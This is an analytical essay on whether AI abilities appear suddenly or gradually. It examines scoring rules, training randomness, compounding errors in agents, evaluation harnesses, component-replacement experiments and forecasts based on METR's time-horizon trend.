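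The first five models rarely passed the last step even when they got every earlier step right, while the other four usually did. This looks more like a weak component, converting dates to the lunar calendar, than a gradual build-up of errors. Accumulated error should have made the predictions worse at each step, not only at the last.

The regression is weak evidence for either explanation. The researchers chose which models to leave out based on performance on the whole test, so those models were almost bound to score above a line fitted to the rest at the final step. Most of the remaining models also scored near zero at that step, and a straight line through such scores predicts other scores near zero.

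There are also reasons to be cautious about the step labels. Only 14 of Qwen2.5-32B's 50 responses reached the last step, and an AI judge decided where each response failed. In one published example, o1 confused the solar New Year with the lunar one at the start of the problem, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, placed the first failure two steps later.

### Thresholds in the training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tests on which the jumps remained under a continuous score, which should have removed them if the scoring rule were the cause. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared each model's scores on 12 tests with its loss instead of its size. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whether they were small and trained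 for longer or large and trained for less time.

On eight tests, scores improved smoothly from the start. The other four tests were two sets of exam questions (MMLU and C-Eval) and two versions of a set of math problems. On these, the models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed gradually.

Du's team rescored the exam questions using the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which is a continuous measure. The flat stretch and the turning point remained. A flat stretch is harder to attribute to the scoring rule than a steep one, because changing the scale can enlarge or shrink an improvement but can't make a constant quantity rise.

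The Brier score was less clear because it improved both before and after the threshold. Du and colleagues don't count the early change as progress on the task, since the Brier score also depends on how a model spreads probability over the wrong options. They did not report a continuous score for the math problems, so exact-match scoring may still explain the flat stretch in those results. An average over thousands of exam questions can also stay flat if the model improves on some while getting worse on others.

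### Luck in training

Most studies of scaling train one model of each size. But training starts from random numbers, and a different seed (the value that determines those numbers) can produce a different result. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of seeds. The hazard-rate study is by a different Zhao.

One task was to add numbers longer than any in training. At many model sizes, the models fell into two clusters, those that could do it and those that could not. The share of successful models increased gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model of each size could see either a sudden jump or a smooth trend, depending on the random seed.

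Suppose successful models score 90% and failed ones score zero, and the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing model sizes. The average score over many seeds rises evenly from 9% to 81%, but a developer who trains one model of each size sees only scores of zero or 90%.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues rescored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous counterpart of exact match, so exact-match scoring had not produced them. Alongside the gradual change in probability, there was also a real threshold, at a smaller size than the one where most models began to succeed. No model with a single layer learned to add the longer numbers, however wide the researchers made it, while some models with three layers did.

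Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the team instead took Qwen2.5 models, reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, and retrained each model from 80 different starting points. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training data, most copies of the smaller model (0.5 billion parameters) scored near zero because they could not produce an answer in the right format. At 10%, the copies' scores split into two clusters, and above 20%, all copies scored around chance or better. The larger model (1.5 billion parameters) consistently scored around chance or better at 10%.

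Zhao and colleagues attribute sudden gains on MMLU mainly to learning the answer format. Results from Du and colleagues suggest that format cannot be the whole explanation, because scores on RACE, a reading comprehension test with a similar multiple-choice format, improved smoothly from the start. They think MMLU differs because its questions are harder and require broader knowledge.

Finding the mechanism behind a jump is a more direct way to show that it is real. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends interventions such as disabling part of a model to see whether the ability disappears. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) looked inside Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten random starts for each size. Abilities appeared sharply, at unpredictable points in training, when a model learned the attention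 patterns (which earlier tokens to draw on when predicting the next one) that the task required. Nobody has repeated the experiment on the largest current models, which are thousands of times larger. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

### When half an answer is worth nothing

Even when a smoother score removes a jump, the score that jumps may be the one that matters. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer's team never claimed exact match was the wrong measure or that researchers should prefer continuous measures. The team objected to inferring an unpredictable change in the model from a jump in the score.

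*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, illustrates the weakness of partial credit with a sum whose answer is 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 has one token wrong but is off by 7,000. Edit distance treats this answer as nearly correct, but someone who needs the sum cannot use it. For that person, the rise from 3% to 59% in the five-token example is a real change in what the model can do, even though its token accuracy improved steadily.

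Schaeffer and colleagues fault exact-match scoring for making steady progress look sudden, while Okawa and colleagues call the averaged score deceptive because it makes progress look smooth when the model still can't draw a small blue triangle. Both concerns are reasonable, since tracking improvement and judging whether a result is usable require different scores.

All-or-nothing scoring also suits agents whose half-finished work is worthless, but its usefulness depends on how success is defined. If a person could finish the agent's work in five minutes, a score of zero greatly understates the value of that work.

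### Sudden on which scale?

Evaluators also choose the units in which they report progress. A common alternative to percentages is log-odds, which the Epoch Capabilities Index uses. In the five-token example, as token accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, exact match gains 5, 9, 16 and 26 percentage points. In log-odds, the gains are nearly constant, at 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.1.

Accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 1% to 8% when the model roughly doubled in size, and from 8% to 80% when it became more than 13 times larger. Per tenfold increase in size, the log-odds rose by about 6.4 in the first interval and 3.4 in the second, so on that scale progress was slower during the famous jump than before it. Much of the apparent suddenness came from the percentage scale and from the absence of any model between 13 and 175 billion parameters. These rates are rough because they rest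 on only three models and a score as low as 1%.

Progress does not always look steady in log-odds, however. The next table shows an agent whose 50% length doubles with every release, with its success rates on an 80-step task calculated from the product formula.

| Release | 50% length | Success on the task | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 steps | 0.4% | | |
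| 2 | 20 steps | 6% | 6 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 40 steps | 25% | 19 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 80 steps | 50% | 25 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 160 steps | 71% | 21 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 320 steps | 84% | 13 | 0.8 |

The same six releases show different patterns of progress depending on the measure. Progress in percentage points is fastest in the middle and then slows, while progress in log-odds slows from the start. The 50% length accelerates when measured in steps, because each release adds twice as many as the last, but grows at a constant rate when measured in doublings.

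Under METR's logistic curve, the log-odds of success on a task of fixed length rise by β × ln(2) each time the time horizon doubles, or about 0.6 when β = 0.86. If an agent's horizon doubles at regular intervals, its log-odds of success therefore rise linearly, while its horizon in minutes grows exponentially. The same underlying improvement can look steady on a graph of the Epoch Capabilities Index and rapidly accelerating on a graph of time horizons.

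The best scale depends on its purpose. Percentage points suit someone who wants the agent for a particular task, because they correspond to the number of attempts that succeed. Doublings of task length are more useful for comparing progress over a wide range of tasks. Anyone who says that progress is or isn't sudden therefore has to specify the scale. But rescaling a score can't change which of two models did better or turn a truly flat stretch into an improvement. Nor can it make the eight tests that improve from the start follow the same course as the four that start improving only at a threshold.

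## What experiments show when components are combined or replaced

Rescoring old results can show whether a jump depends on the scoring rule. To find out why an agent fails to finish a task, researchers have to vary the agent or the task. They can test skills separately and then in sequence, compare how far agents get with how often they finish, or replace one part of a system and keep the rest the same.

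### Robot skills alone and in sequence

Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, tested the same robot skills both ways in BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulator of household chores. An AI agent divides each chore into skills, such as moving to an object or opening a door. For each skill, it calls a model that turns camera images and a short instruction into movements. Another model then inspects the camera views, and the agent moves on, tries again or changes its plan.

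For the isolated test, the simulator restored a moment from a human-controlled demonstration just before the skill began.

| Skill | Successes | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Move to an object | 27 | 35 |
| Pick up an object | 28 | 29 |
| Place an object in something | 11 | 13 |
| Place an object on something | 6 | 6 |
| Open a door | 7 | 7 |
| Close a door | 4 | 6 |
| Turn on a switch | 7 | 8 |
| All skills | 90 | 104 |

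The team then had the agent combine these skills in ten chores, with three attempts at each. Each skill now started wherever the previous one had left the robot. A person watched the videos and counted how much of a reference plan the robot completed. The average over the 30 attempts was 19.5%. The robot completed about half of the plan for turning on a radio (4 skills) and for making microwave popcorn (8 skills), 6% of the plan for freezing pies (26 skills), and none of the plan for hiding Easter eggs. In the one round the team analyzed in detail, the robot finished only the radio task.

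Multiplying the step success rates accounts for part of this decline. With the pooled step accuracy of 87% and the length of each plan, the product formula predicts about two finished chores out of ten, so finishing only one is weak evidence that the skills combine badly. The average progress is stronger evidence, because it was less than half the roughly 45% the formula predicts for a robot that stops at its first failure, even though the real robot was allowed to retry. In the detailed round, 43% of its attempts at a skill succeeded (100 of 232), half the rate for skills tested in isolation. Repeated attempts at the same difficult moment account for some of that drop.

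Rui's team attributes the rest to what it calls semantic handoff failures, in which a skill succeeds by its own standard but leaves the robot in a state from which the next skill can't start. The robot may move until a can is visible but stop too far away to grasp it. Opening a door may push the next object out of view. The skills were trained on cleaned-up demonstrations, which contain few starting states like these.

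In the detailed round, the team used an AI model to sort 130 failed attempts by cause. In 58, the robot made the wrong movement, for example by failing to close its grip. In 37, it couldn't find the right object, and in 35, it stopped too far from the object it needed. Two of the researchers confirmed 20 of the 21 failures they could judge from the images but did not check the causes.

The team also changed the rule for when a movement counts as complete. Under the looser rule, which only required the robot to reach the right area, it finished none of the ten chores. When the rule required the target to be within arm's reach, the robot went back to the radio and switched it on. The team ran each chore only once under each rule, so the result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how large the effect is.

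The comparison has other weaknesses. Some isolated rates are based on six or seven attempts, the two tests defined success differently, and the progress score gave no credit for a valid plan that differed from the reference. A better test would restore a clean starting state before every skill in the chain. If success then rose to the level the product formula predicts, the handoffs would explain the gap. The team's setup couldn't restore states during a live run.

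Software agents can have the same problem, for instance when an earlier step leaves a file half-edited. Predictions of whole-task success will then be too high if they are based on step accuracy measured from prepared starting points.

### Getting further and reaching the end

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how many steps models complete, and whether they finish, on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished, while Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10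 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

Three of the ten attempts finished, and they account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps behind the average of 22. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6, so about four-fifths of the improvement in the average came from the three that finished.

These figures can be compared with what the product formula predicts if all 32 steps are equally difficult and an attempt ends at the first failure. An agent that averages 16 steps would then have a step accuracy of about 95.3% and finish 22% of the time, and one that averages 22 steps would have a step accuracy of about 97.6% and finish 46% of the time. Halving the error rate would thus add six steps to the average and 24 percentage points to the completion rate. Both models finished less often than predicted, but an agent with a 22% chance of success would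 still fail all ten attempts about one time in eleven. Ten attempts are also too few to show that the later version of Mythos Preview was better at finishing.

After a first failure, the agents could keep working until they had used 100 million tokens, and their average progress was still rising at that limit. AISI expects a larger token budget to improve the results, so some attempts went unfinished more because of the budget than because the agents lacked an ability.

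AISI also tests individual cyber skills in self-contained challenges. AISI reports that Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest, which would take experts at least eight hours, with a budget of only 2.5 million tokens. The model's completion rate on the network exercise was lower, at 60%. But that exercise is longer as well as more varied, so the difficulty of combining skills can't explain the whole gap.

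When a model gets stuck partway through a task, the failure also reveals little about the components needed for later steps. AISI built a second exercise, Cooling Tower, around the computers that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in a part of the network with ordinary computers, so AISI cautioned that the result didn't show the model was bad at the industrial part. The later version finished in 3 of 10 attempts. Neither exercise has active defenders, so success on either doesn't show that a model could attack a well-protected network.

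Everyday computer work shows a similar gap between partial and complete success. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains 108 tasks on a simulated desktop. They take people a median of about 1.6 hours, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which used the same tests. The best setup in the original evaluation, Claude Opus 4.8 with maximum reasoning, scored 54.8% with partial credit but completed 20.6% of the tasks. It therefore earned an average of about 43% credit on the tasks it failed, so fewer than half of those can have been at least 90% complete.

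A large gap between success on individual parts and success on whole tasks doesn't by itself show that an agent is bad at combining steps. *EarthVerse* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 AI systems on 405 investigations of natural disasters. In each, the agent must choose among about 34 files of reports and measurements, then calculate and explain what happened. Each answer has about 27 separately scored parts on average. The best system got 84.65% of these parts right, but no system got at least 95% of the parts right on more than 34.81% of the tasks. Cui and colleagues conclude that agents often complete individual steps without keeping the whole chain consistent.

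These figures fit another explanation at least as well, which is that mistakes are concentrated in certain tasks. With 27 parts, a score of 95% allows one mistake. If mistakes were independent, a system with 84.65% accuracy would reach that score on only about 7% of the tasks. The observed figure is five times higher, so mistakes must cluster heavily in some tasks and be almost absent from others. A single wrong choice, such as the wrong time window, can spoil a total, a comparison and the explanation built on them. The calculation is rough, because some tasks have fewer parts than others and the two best scores may belong to different systems. Still, these agents did considerably better than multiplying the success rates of individual parts would predict, whereas the robot did worse when it performed its steps in sequence.

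### When a person carries out the steps

AI can also supply some components of a task while a person supplies the others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues, describes a randomized trial of this with 153 novices in a laboratory. Language models had beaten experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, raising concern that they could help untrained people do dangerous work. But written tests don't measure hands-on skill or whether a novice can get useful advice from a model and act on it.

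Access to language models did not significantly increase the share of participants who completed the core sequence of tasks. The researchers estimated that access made success on a typical single task about 1.4 times as likely, with wide uncertainty.

These two results are compatible. If help multiplied the success rate by 1.4 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by 2.7. A trial of this size could still miss that effect if few people finish with or without help. For example, if 5% of people finish without help and 10% with it, a standard statistical test with about 76 people in each group would detect the difference only about one time in five. Hong and colleagues registered their analysis before they knew who had received help, so they couldn't choose a more favorable outcome afterward, but a rare outcome still provides little information.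 The result is therefore weak evidence that the models provided no help. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and later ones may be more useful.

Nadgir and colleagues found a clear benefit in a different kind of work, computational reproducibility. In a small randomized experiment, people reproduced 20 papers in machine learning and social science, with or without an AI agent. Working with an agent cut the time by more than half. One-fifth of the sessions without an agent hit the three-hour limit before the person finished, while every session with an agent ended in time.

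One likely reason for the difference is that the coding agent could do much of the work itself, while the laboratory novices still had to carry out every physical step. Better advice improves planning and troubleshooting, but the novices' manual skill may still limit their success. The experiments also differed in participants, tasks and AI models, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

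### One model, two kinds of memory

A cleaner way to find a bottleneck is to keep the model the same and change one thing around it. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, provides a striking example. It consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The agent has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan and carry out its moves. People can solve all of the games. Scores depend on how many actions the agent needs compared with people, not just on how many games it solves.

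When ARC Prize released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%, according to ARC Prize's paper. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on July 24, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% in the same kind of test and 99.9% with a different harness.

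ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward whatever notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
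|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The often-quoted figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels. At maximum effort, changing the harness added 36 points and reduced the cost of the test from $26,098 to $17,332.

Reasoning effort also made less difference with the Provider Adapter. Across effort settings, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness but lay within about three points of each other with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no extra reasoning in the Provider Adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. Memory seems to have been the bottleneck, and extra reasoning seems to have partly compensated, perhaps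 because the model could work out again what it had lost. This doesn't explain why the low setting did worse than no extra reasoning.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had offered an explanation for the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some short notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the model also lost its oldest moves. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarized older material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about one-sixth as much text.

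OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than its official score. ARC Prize's later results for Astra support the explanation, although they don't separate the benefit of keeping the reasoning from that of summarizing.

Memory did not explain all the differences in score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a harness with memory and code tools that scored only 5.2% on the public games in May 2026. Another harness scored 95.3% in April because ARC Prize had built as much human intelligence into it as possible. When a harness raises a score by solving the hard part of the task, the score is weak evidence of the model's ability. The Provider Adapter gives the model no built-in knowledge of the games.

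Working out the rules appears to be another major bottleneck. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even in games they eventually solved. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

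These experiments also show how easily a change of harness can be mistaken for progress in the model. Many reports, including TNW's by its own admission, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared OpenAI's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, which also came from different harnesses. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, told The Decoder that different settings were acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported."

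Still, not all of the rise came from the harness. The best official score in the Standard harness rose from 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) to 62.7% (Astra) in about six weeks. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calls the model "a meaningful step change". ARC Prize now plans to publish scores from both harnesses. Researchers need the Standard scores to compare models, but the other scores are more useful to customers who will use the provider's memory features.

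### The best harness depends on the model

The 39 reproduction tasks described earlier provide a second test with the model held fixed. Nadgir and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in a third harness, OpenCode.

| Harness | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 51.3% | 100% |
| OpenCode | 84.6% | 82.1% |
| The developer's own (Codex CLI or Claude Code) | 94.9% | 92.3% |

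Someone who tested the models only in CORE-Agent would conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at this work, but in the other two rows the models differ by a single task. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the harness by adjusting every model's score by the same amount.

More reasoning made much less difference. In Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 scored 92.3% at its low setting and 97.4% at its highest, a gain of two tasks. Scores this close to the maximum left little room for improvement. The comparison between harnesses also isn't perfectly controlled, because GPT-5.4 ran at a higher reasoning setting in OpenCode than in the other two.

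A harness also contains many parts, so researchers can't tell which part mattered just by changing the harness. Nadgir's team had to read the logs to learn that agents in CORE-Agent more often abandoned the original code. Researchers need to replace something smaller than a whole harness to establish a cause by experiment.

### Supplying a perfect component

In an oracle experiment, researchers replace a component's output with the correct answer and run the rest of the system as before. If end-to-end success rises, the component was limiting the system, and the size of the rise is an estimate of how much fixing the component would help, even before anyone knows how to fix it.

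If success does not rise, the conclusion is less certain. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) applied the method to a modular system for financial decisions. One component, the detector, estimates the state of the market, such as a rising market or a crisis. The next, the generator, uses that estimate to simulate possible returns. The detector performed poorly, and the share of crises it recognized fell from 54% to 7% as extreme market movements became more common in the tests. Yet giving the generator the true state of the market hardly changed the final score. The difference over 16 paired runs was 0.041, with an uncertainty of 0.153.

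The generator made little use of the market state it received, so the results don't show that the detector was unimportant. Even when given the true market state, the generator reproduced only 29% of the real difference in average returns between rising markets and crises. A simpler replacement, which drew on past returns from the same market state, reproduced all of that difference and raised the final score from 0.56 to 0.85. Only bypassing the generator closed the entire performance gap.

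The perfect detector had no effect because the next component discarded most of its information. The researchers did not test all four combinations of detector (real or perfect) and generator (weak or strong), so their results don't show whether the detector matters. As in the earlier four-component task, an improvement that adds little while another component is weak may add a lot once that component is fixed.

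The opposite mistake is to credit a component with an improvement that came from something added alongside it. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (Zhang and Chang, 2026) discusses a system called Outcome Monitors, which checks an agent for signs of trouble and includes information about how to recover with each warning. Agents with the system completed more tasks, but this doesn't establish that it detects trouble well, because the recovery information may have caused the improvement.

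Its developers tested whether the timing of warnings mattered by comparing them with a placebo that issued the same number of warnings at other points in the task. Timing made no detectable difference, with an estimated effect of 0.88 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4.39 to 6.14), but changing the recovery information did. Further work on the recovery information would therefore do more to improve the system than more precise warnings, although the interval still allows for a modest benefit from timing.

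Zhang and Chang separate the two effects with a simple identity. Let *S*(monitor, help) be the success rate with a given monitor and a given kind of help. Then the total gain from replacing both is:

[*S*(new, new) − *S*(old, new)] + [*S*(old, new) − *S*(old, old)]

The first bracket is the effect of the monitor when the new help is available, and the second is the effect of the help with the old monitor. If the old system never issued warnings, nobody would have received the new help, so the second bracket is zero however good the help is. The formula then assigns the entire gain to the monitor. The placebo, which also issues warnings, is therefore a better comparison than no monitor.

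Few published experiments allow this kind of separation. Zhang and Chang collected 348 studies that replaced a decision-making component of an agent and examined 94 results in detail, 92 of them from those studies. Only 33 of the 94 results compared success on tasks the agents had actually carried out, and 14 of those 33 included a measure of uncertainty for the comparison. Many of the others measured something narrower, such as whether the agent chose the right tool. Zhang and Chang selected the results for their relevance, so these proportions don't describe the whole field. But a better component score is not enough to show that agents finish more tasks.

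### Is combining a skill of its own?

The product formula treats a task as nothing more than its steps. If joining the steps can also fail, it needs another factor. Suppose a task has *n* parts, the agent completes each part with probability *p*, and it carries the result of one part correctly into the next with probability *c*. Then:

P(success) = *p*ⁿ × *c*ⁿ⁻¹

If an agent succeeds at each of five parts 95% of the time and never fails at a join, it completes the whole task 77% of the time. That rate drops to 51% if *c* is 0.9 and to 5% if *c* is 0.5. An agent that can't join parts at all will always fail, however well it does each part. In the robot experiment, a poor handoff lowers *c*. For a language model, *c* might represent the ability to keep an intermediate answer and use it in the next calculation.

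In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested whether a model can acquire this ability through reinforcement learning. They invented an arithmetic with coded symbols for numbers, so that a small language model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, could not rely on familiar sums. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of operations, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting number.

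The researchers first trained the model on worked solutions to both kinds of problem. For one version, they added solutions to two-part problems, where the answer to the first part became an input to the second. They then trained both versions with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts, rewarding only a correct final answer.

The version that had seen two-part examples improved substantially on the longer chains. The other did not improve, although it had learned to solve the individual parts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that, in their experiment, reinforcement learning could extend an existing ability to combine steps but not create one.

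All-or-nothing scoring is a plausible explanation. The model made eight attempts at each problem during training. If it could solve a chain only once in a thousand attempts, all eight would fail more than 99% of the time, and training would have no success to reinforce. Two-part examples may have raised the success rate enough for the reward to have an effect. The experiment did not directly test this explanation, which is inferred from the training method.

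Krishnamurthy's team acknowledges a contrary result from Yuan and colleagues (2025), who found in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine basic skills it already has. The two studies used different tasks and training data, and if a model occasionally combines skills by luck, reinforcement learning could reward those successes. Krishnamurthy and colleagues claim only that some examples of combination appeared essential in their setting. Their experiment used one small model and three training runs per condition, so it can't establish how the largest models learn.

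The difficulty of the practice problems mattered as well. The researchers also trained models to solve problems of two to five steps by working backward from the result. These models scored 39% on problems of six to nine steps that asked for the starting number. More practice on short problems lowered the score to 26%, while practice on the longer ones raised it to 96%. Success on short tasks didn't automatically carry over to longer ones, even when they required the same operations.

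A model may be able to produce its own training examples of combined solutions. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had small models solve the parts of a problem separately, joined the answers with a fixed rule, and trained the models on the combined solutions. One task was to find a route through a grid of connected rooms. The models started with single rooms and worked up to 13 rooms over 12 rounds of training.

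The result depended heavily on how well the model had learned the single room. A model that started at 99.4% accuracy on one room ended with an average of 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started at 79.9% ended with only 19.4%. If a model solved each room separately with independent errors, multiplying the accuracies for each room would give averages of about 96% and 25%, so multiplication roughly predicts the strong dependence on initial accuracy. The mistakes also enter the training examples, which can teach the model wrong routes.

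Correct partial answers can still produce a wrong final answer if the rule for combining them is wrong. In an addition task, Shin and colleagues split long numbers into blocks, had the models add the matching blocks, and placed the answers side by side. This gives the wrong sum whenever a digit has to be carried from one block to the next. Models trained on these examples improved at first, then got worse. When the researchers removed the sums that needed such a carry from the training data, the models kept improving and learned to solve many of the excluded cases.

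Another gap remained in a task about finding the longest run of a repeated symbol. Joining two short strings could form a run longer than any in either string, but the joining rule never produced correct examples of this. Although the models' average score was high, their accuracy fell close to zero when the combined run was three symbols longer than the longest run in either string.

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided how to divide each problem, which is often the hardest part of real work. But Shin's team also found that briefly training a model on combined solutions can prepare it for reinforcement learning when it would otherwise almost never succeed. If larger models respond the same way, a modest change in training data could let a model combine the components it already has to complete whole tasks, with little change in its scores on the components.

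## Forecasting end-to-end performance from its components

An agent can go from failing a task to finishing it while its individual components hardly change, so it is hard to predict when it will succeed. Forecasters have two main methods. They can fit a curve to past success rates on whole tasks and extend it, or they can forecast each component separately and combine the forecasts, usually by multiplying them.

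The earlier task had three components with a 50% success rate and one with a 10% success rate. Suppose each component gains one unit of log-odds per release, and a forecaster who has seen releases 0 and 1 wants to predict releases 2 and 3.

| Release | Three stronger components | Weak component | End-to-end success | Line through the percentages | Line through the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
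| 0 | 50% | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 88% | 45% | 31% | 17% | 44% |
| 3 | 95% | 69% | 60% | 25% | 86% |

Both lines fit the first two results perfectly, but by release 3 one is 35 points too low and the other 26 points too high. Extending each component's trend and multiplying the results would give every figure correctly, but only because the example follows the product formula. In real work, forecasters first have to identify the components, which may depend on each other.

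### Extending the time-horizon trend

The best-known whole-task forecasts extend METR's time horizons. The calculation needs the current horizon, the target and the time a horizon takes to double:

wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

Going from one hour to a month of work, or 167 hours, takes about 7.4 doublings. An error of one month in the doubling time therefore moves the predicted date by more than seven months.

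The doubling time depends on which years go into the fit. METR's original data gave about seven months for 2019 to 2025. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), a January 2026 update that used a revised set of tasks, found 89 days for models since 2024. Later estimates are near four months, the figure Newsroom America gives. After METR's November 2026 update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a figure of 3.6 months from the news site The Information.

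The next table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025 and applies three of these rates.

| Doubling time | Horizon expected in September 2026 | Date of a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6 hours | mid-2029 |
| 4 months | 23 hours | August 2027 |
| 89 days | 75 hours | December 2026 |

In March 2025, METR projected that AI would reach a one-month task horizon between late 2028 and early 2031, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). Faisal's article reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can do tasks that take a human about one work week. If that means 40 hours, the seven-month doubling trend put the horizon too low by a factor of almost seven, and the 89-day doubling trend put it too high by a factor of almost two. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks since its projection and the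 figure for Astra is secondhand.

METR's researchers had already seen signs of faster progress when they made the projection. According to Infobae, horizons had doubled about every three months in 2024. A forecaster in early 2025 had to extrapolate from either six years of slower growth or one year of faster growth, and the longer record turned out to give the less accurate forecast.

### The limits of the task suite

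Extrapolating a trend also requires a reliable estimate for the latest models, which METR has had trouble producing. To estimate an agent's horizon, evaluators need some tasks that it usually fails, but Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model's estimated horizon of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might be a statistical artifact.

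The human times for the longest tasks are also uncertain. As of January 2026, METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. It also warned that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. By May, it was describing estimates of horizons above 16 hours as unreliable.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Gary Marcus objected that this limit applies only to the 50% horizon, and that the same tasks leave plenty of room to measure progress if evaluators demand 80% or 95% success. He is right that a test can be too easy at one level of reliability and still useful at another. But horizons at very high success rates depend so heavily on the choice of curve that they are a poor basis for long extrapolations.

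Some of the harder tasks in METR's update of November 20, 2026 require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that the abilities of public models are also getting harder to measure.

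These results support a criticism that Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, had made of the older tasks. A computer can score them, they involve no other people or agents, mistakes rarely carry a penalty, and resources are rarely limited. A forecast based on such tasks may be accurate for similar tasks but wrong about ordinary jobs.

### When ten times longer is not ten times harder

Even on METR's own tasks, equal multiples of human time do not stand for equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian showed this by reanalyzing the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that a task becomes harder for an AI by the same amount each time its human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship instead:

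log-odds of success = α − β × *f*(log₂ *t*)

Here α is the AI's ability, β is a slope that all the AIs share, and *f* converts the time a task takes a human into a difficulty. The curve *f* can bend, but it can't fall as tasks get longer.

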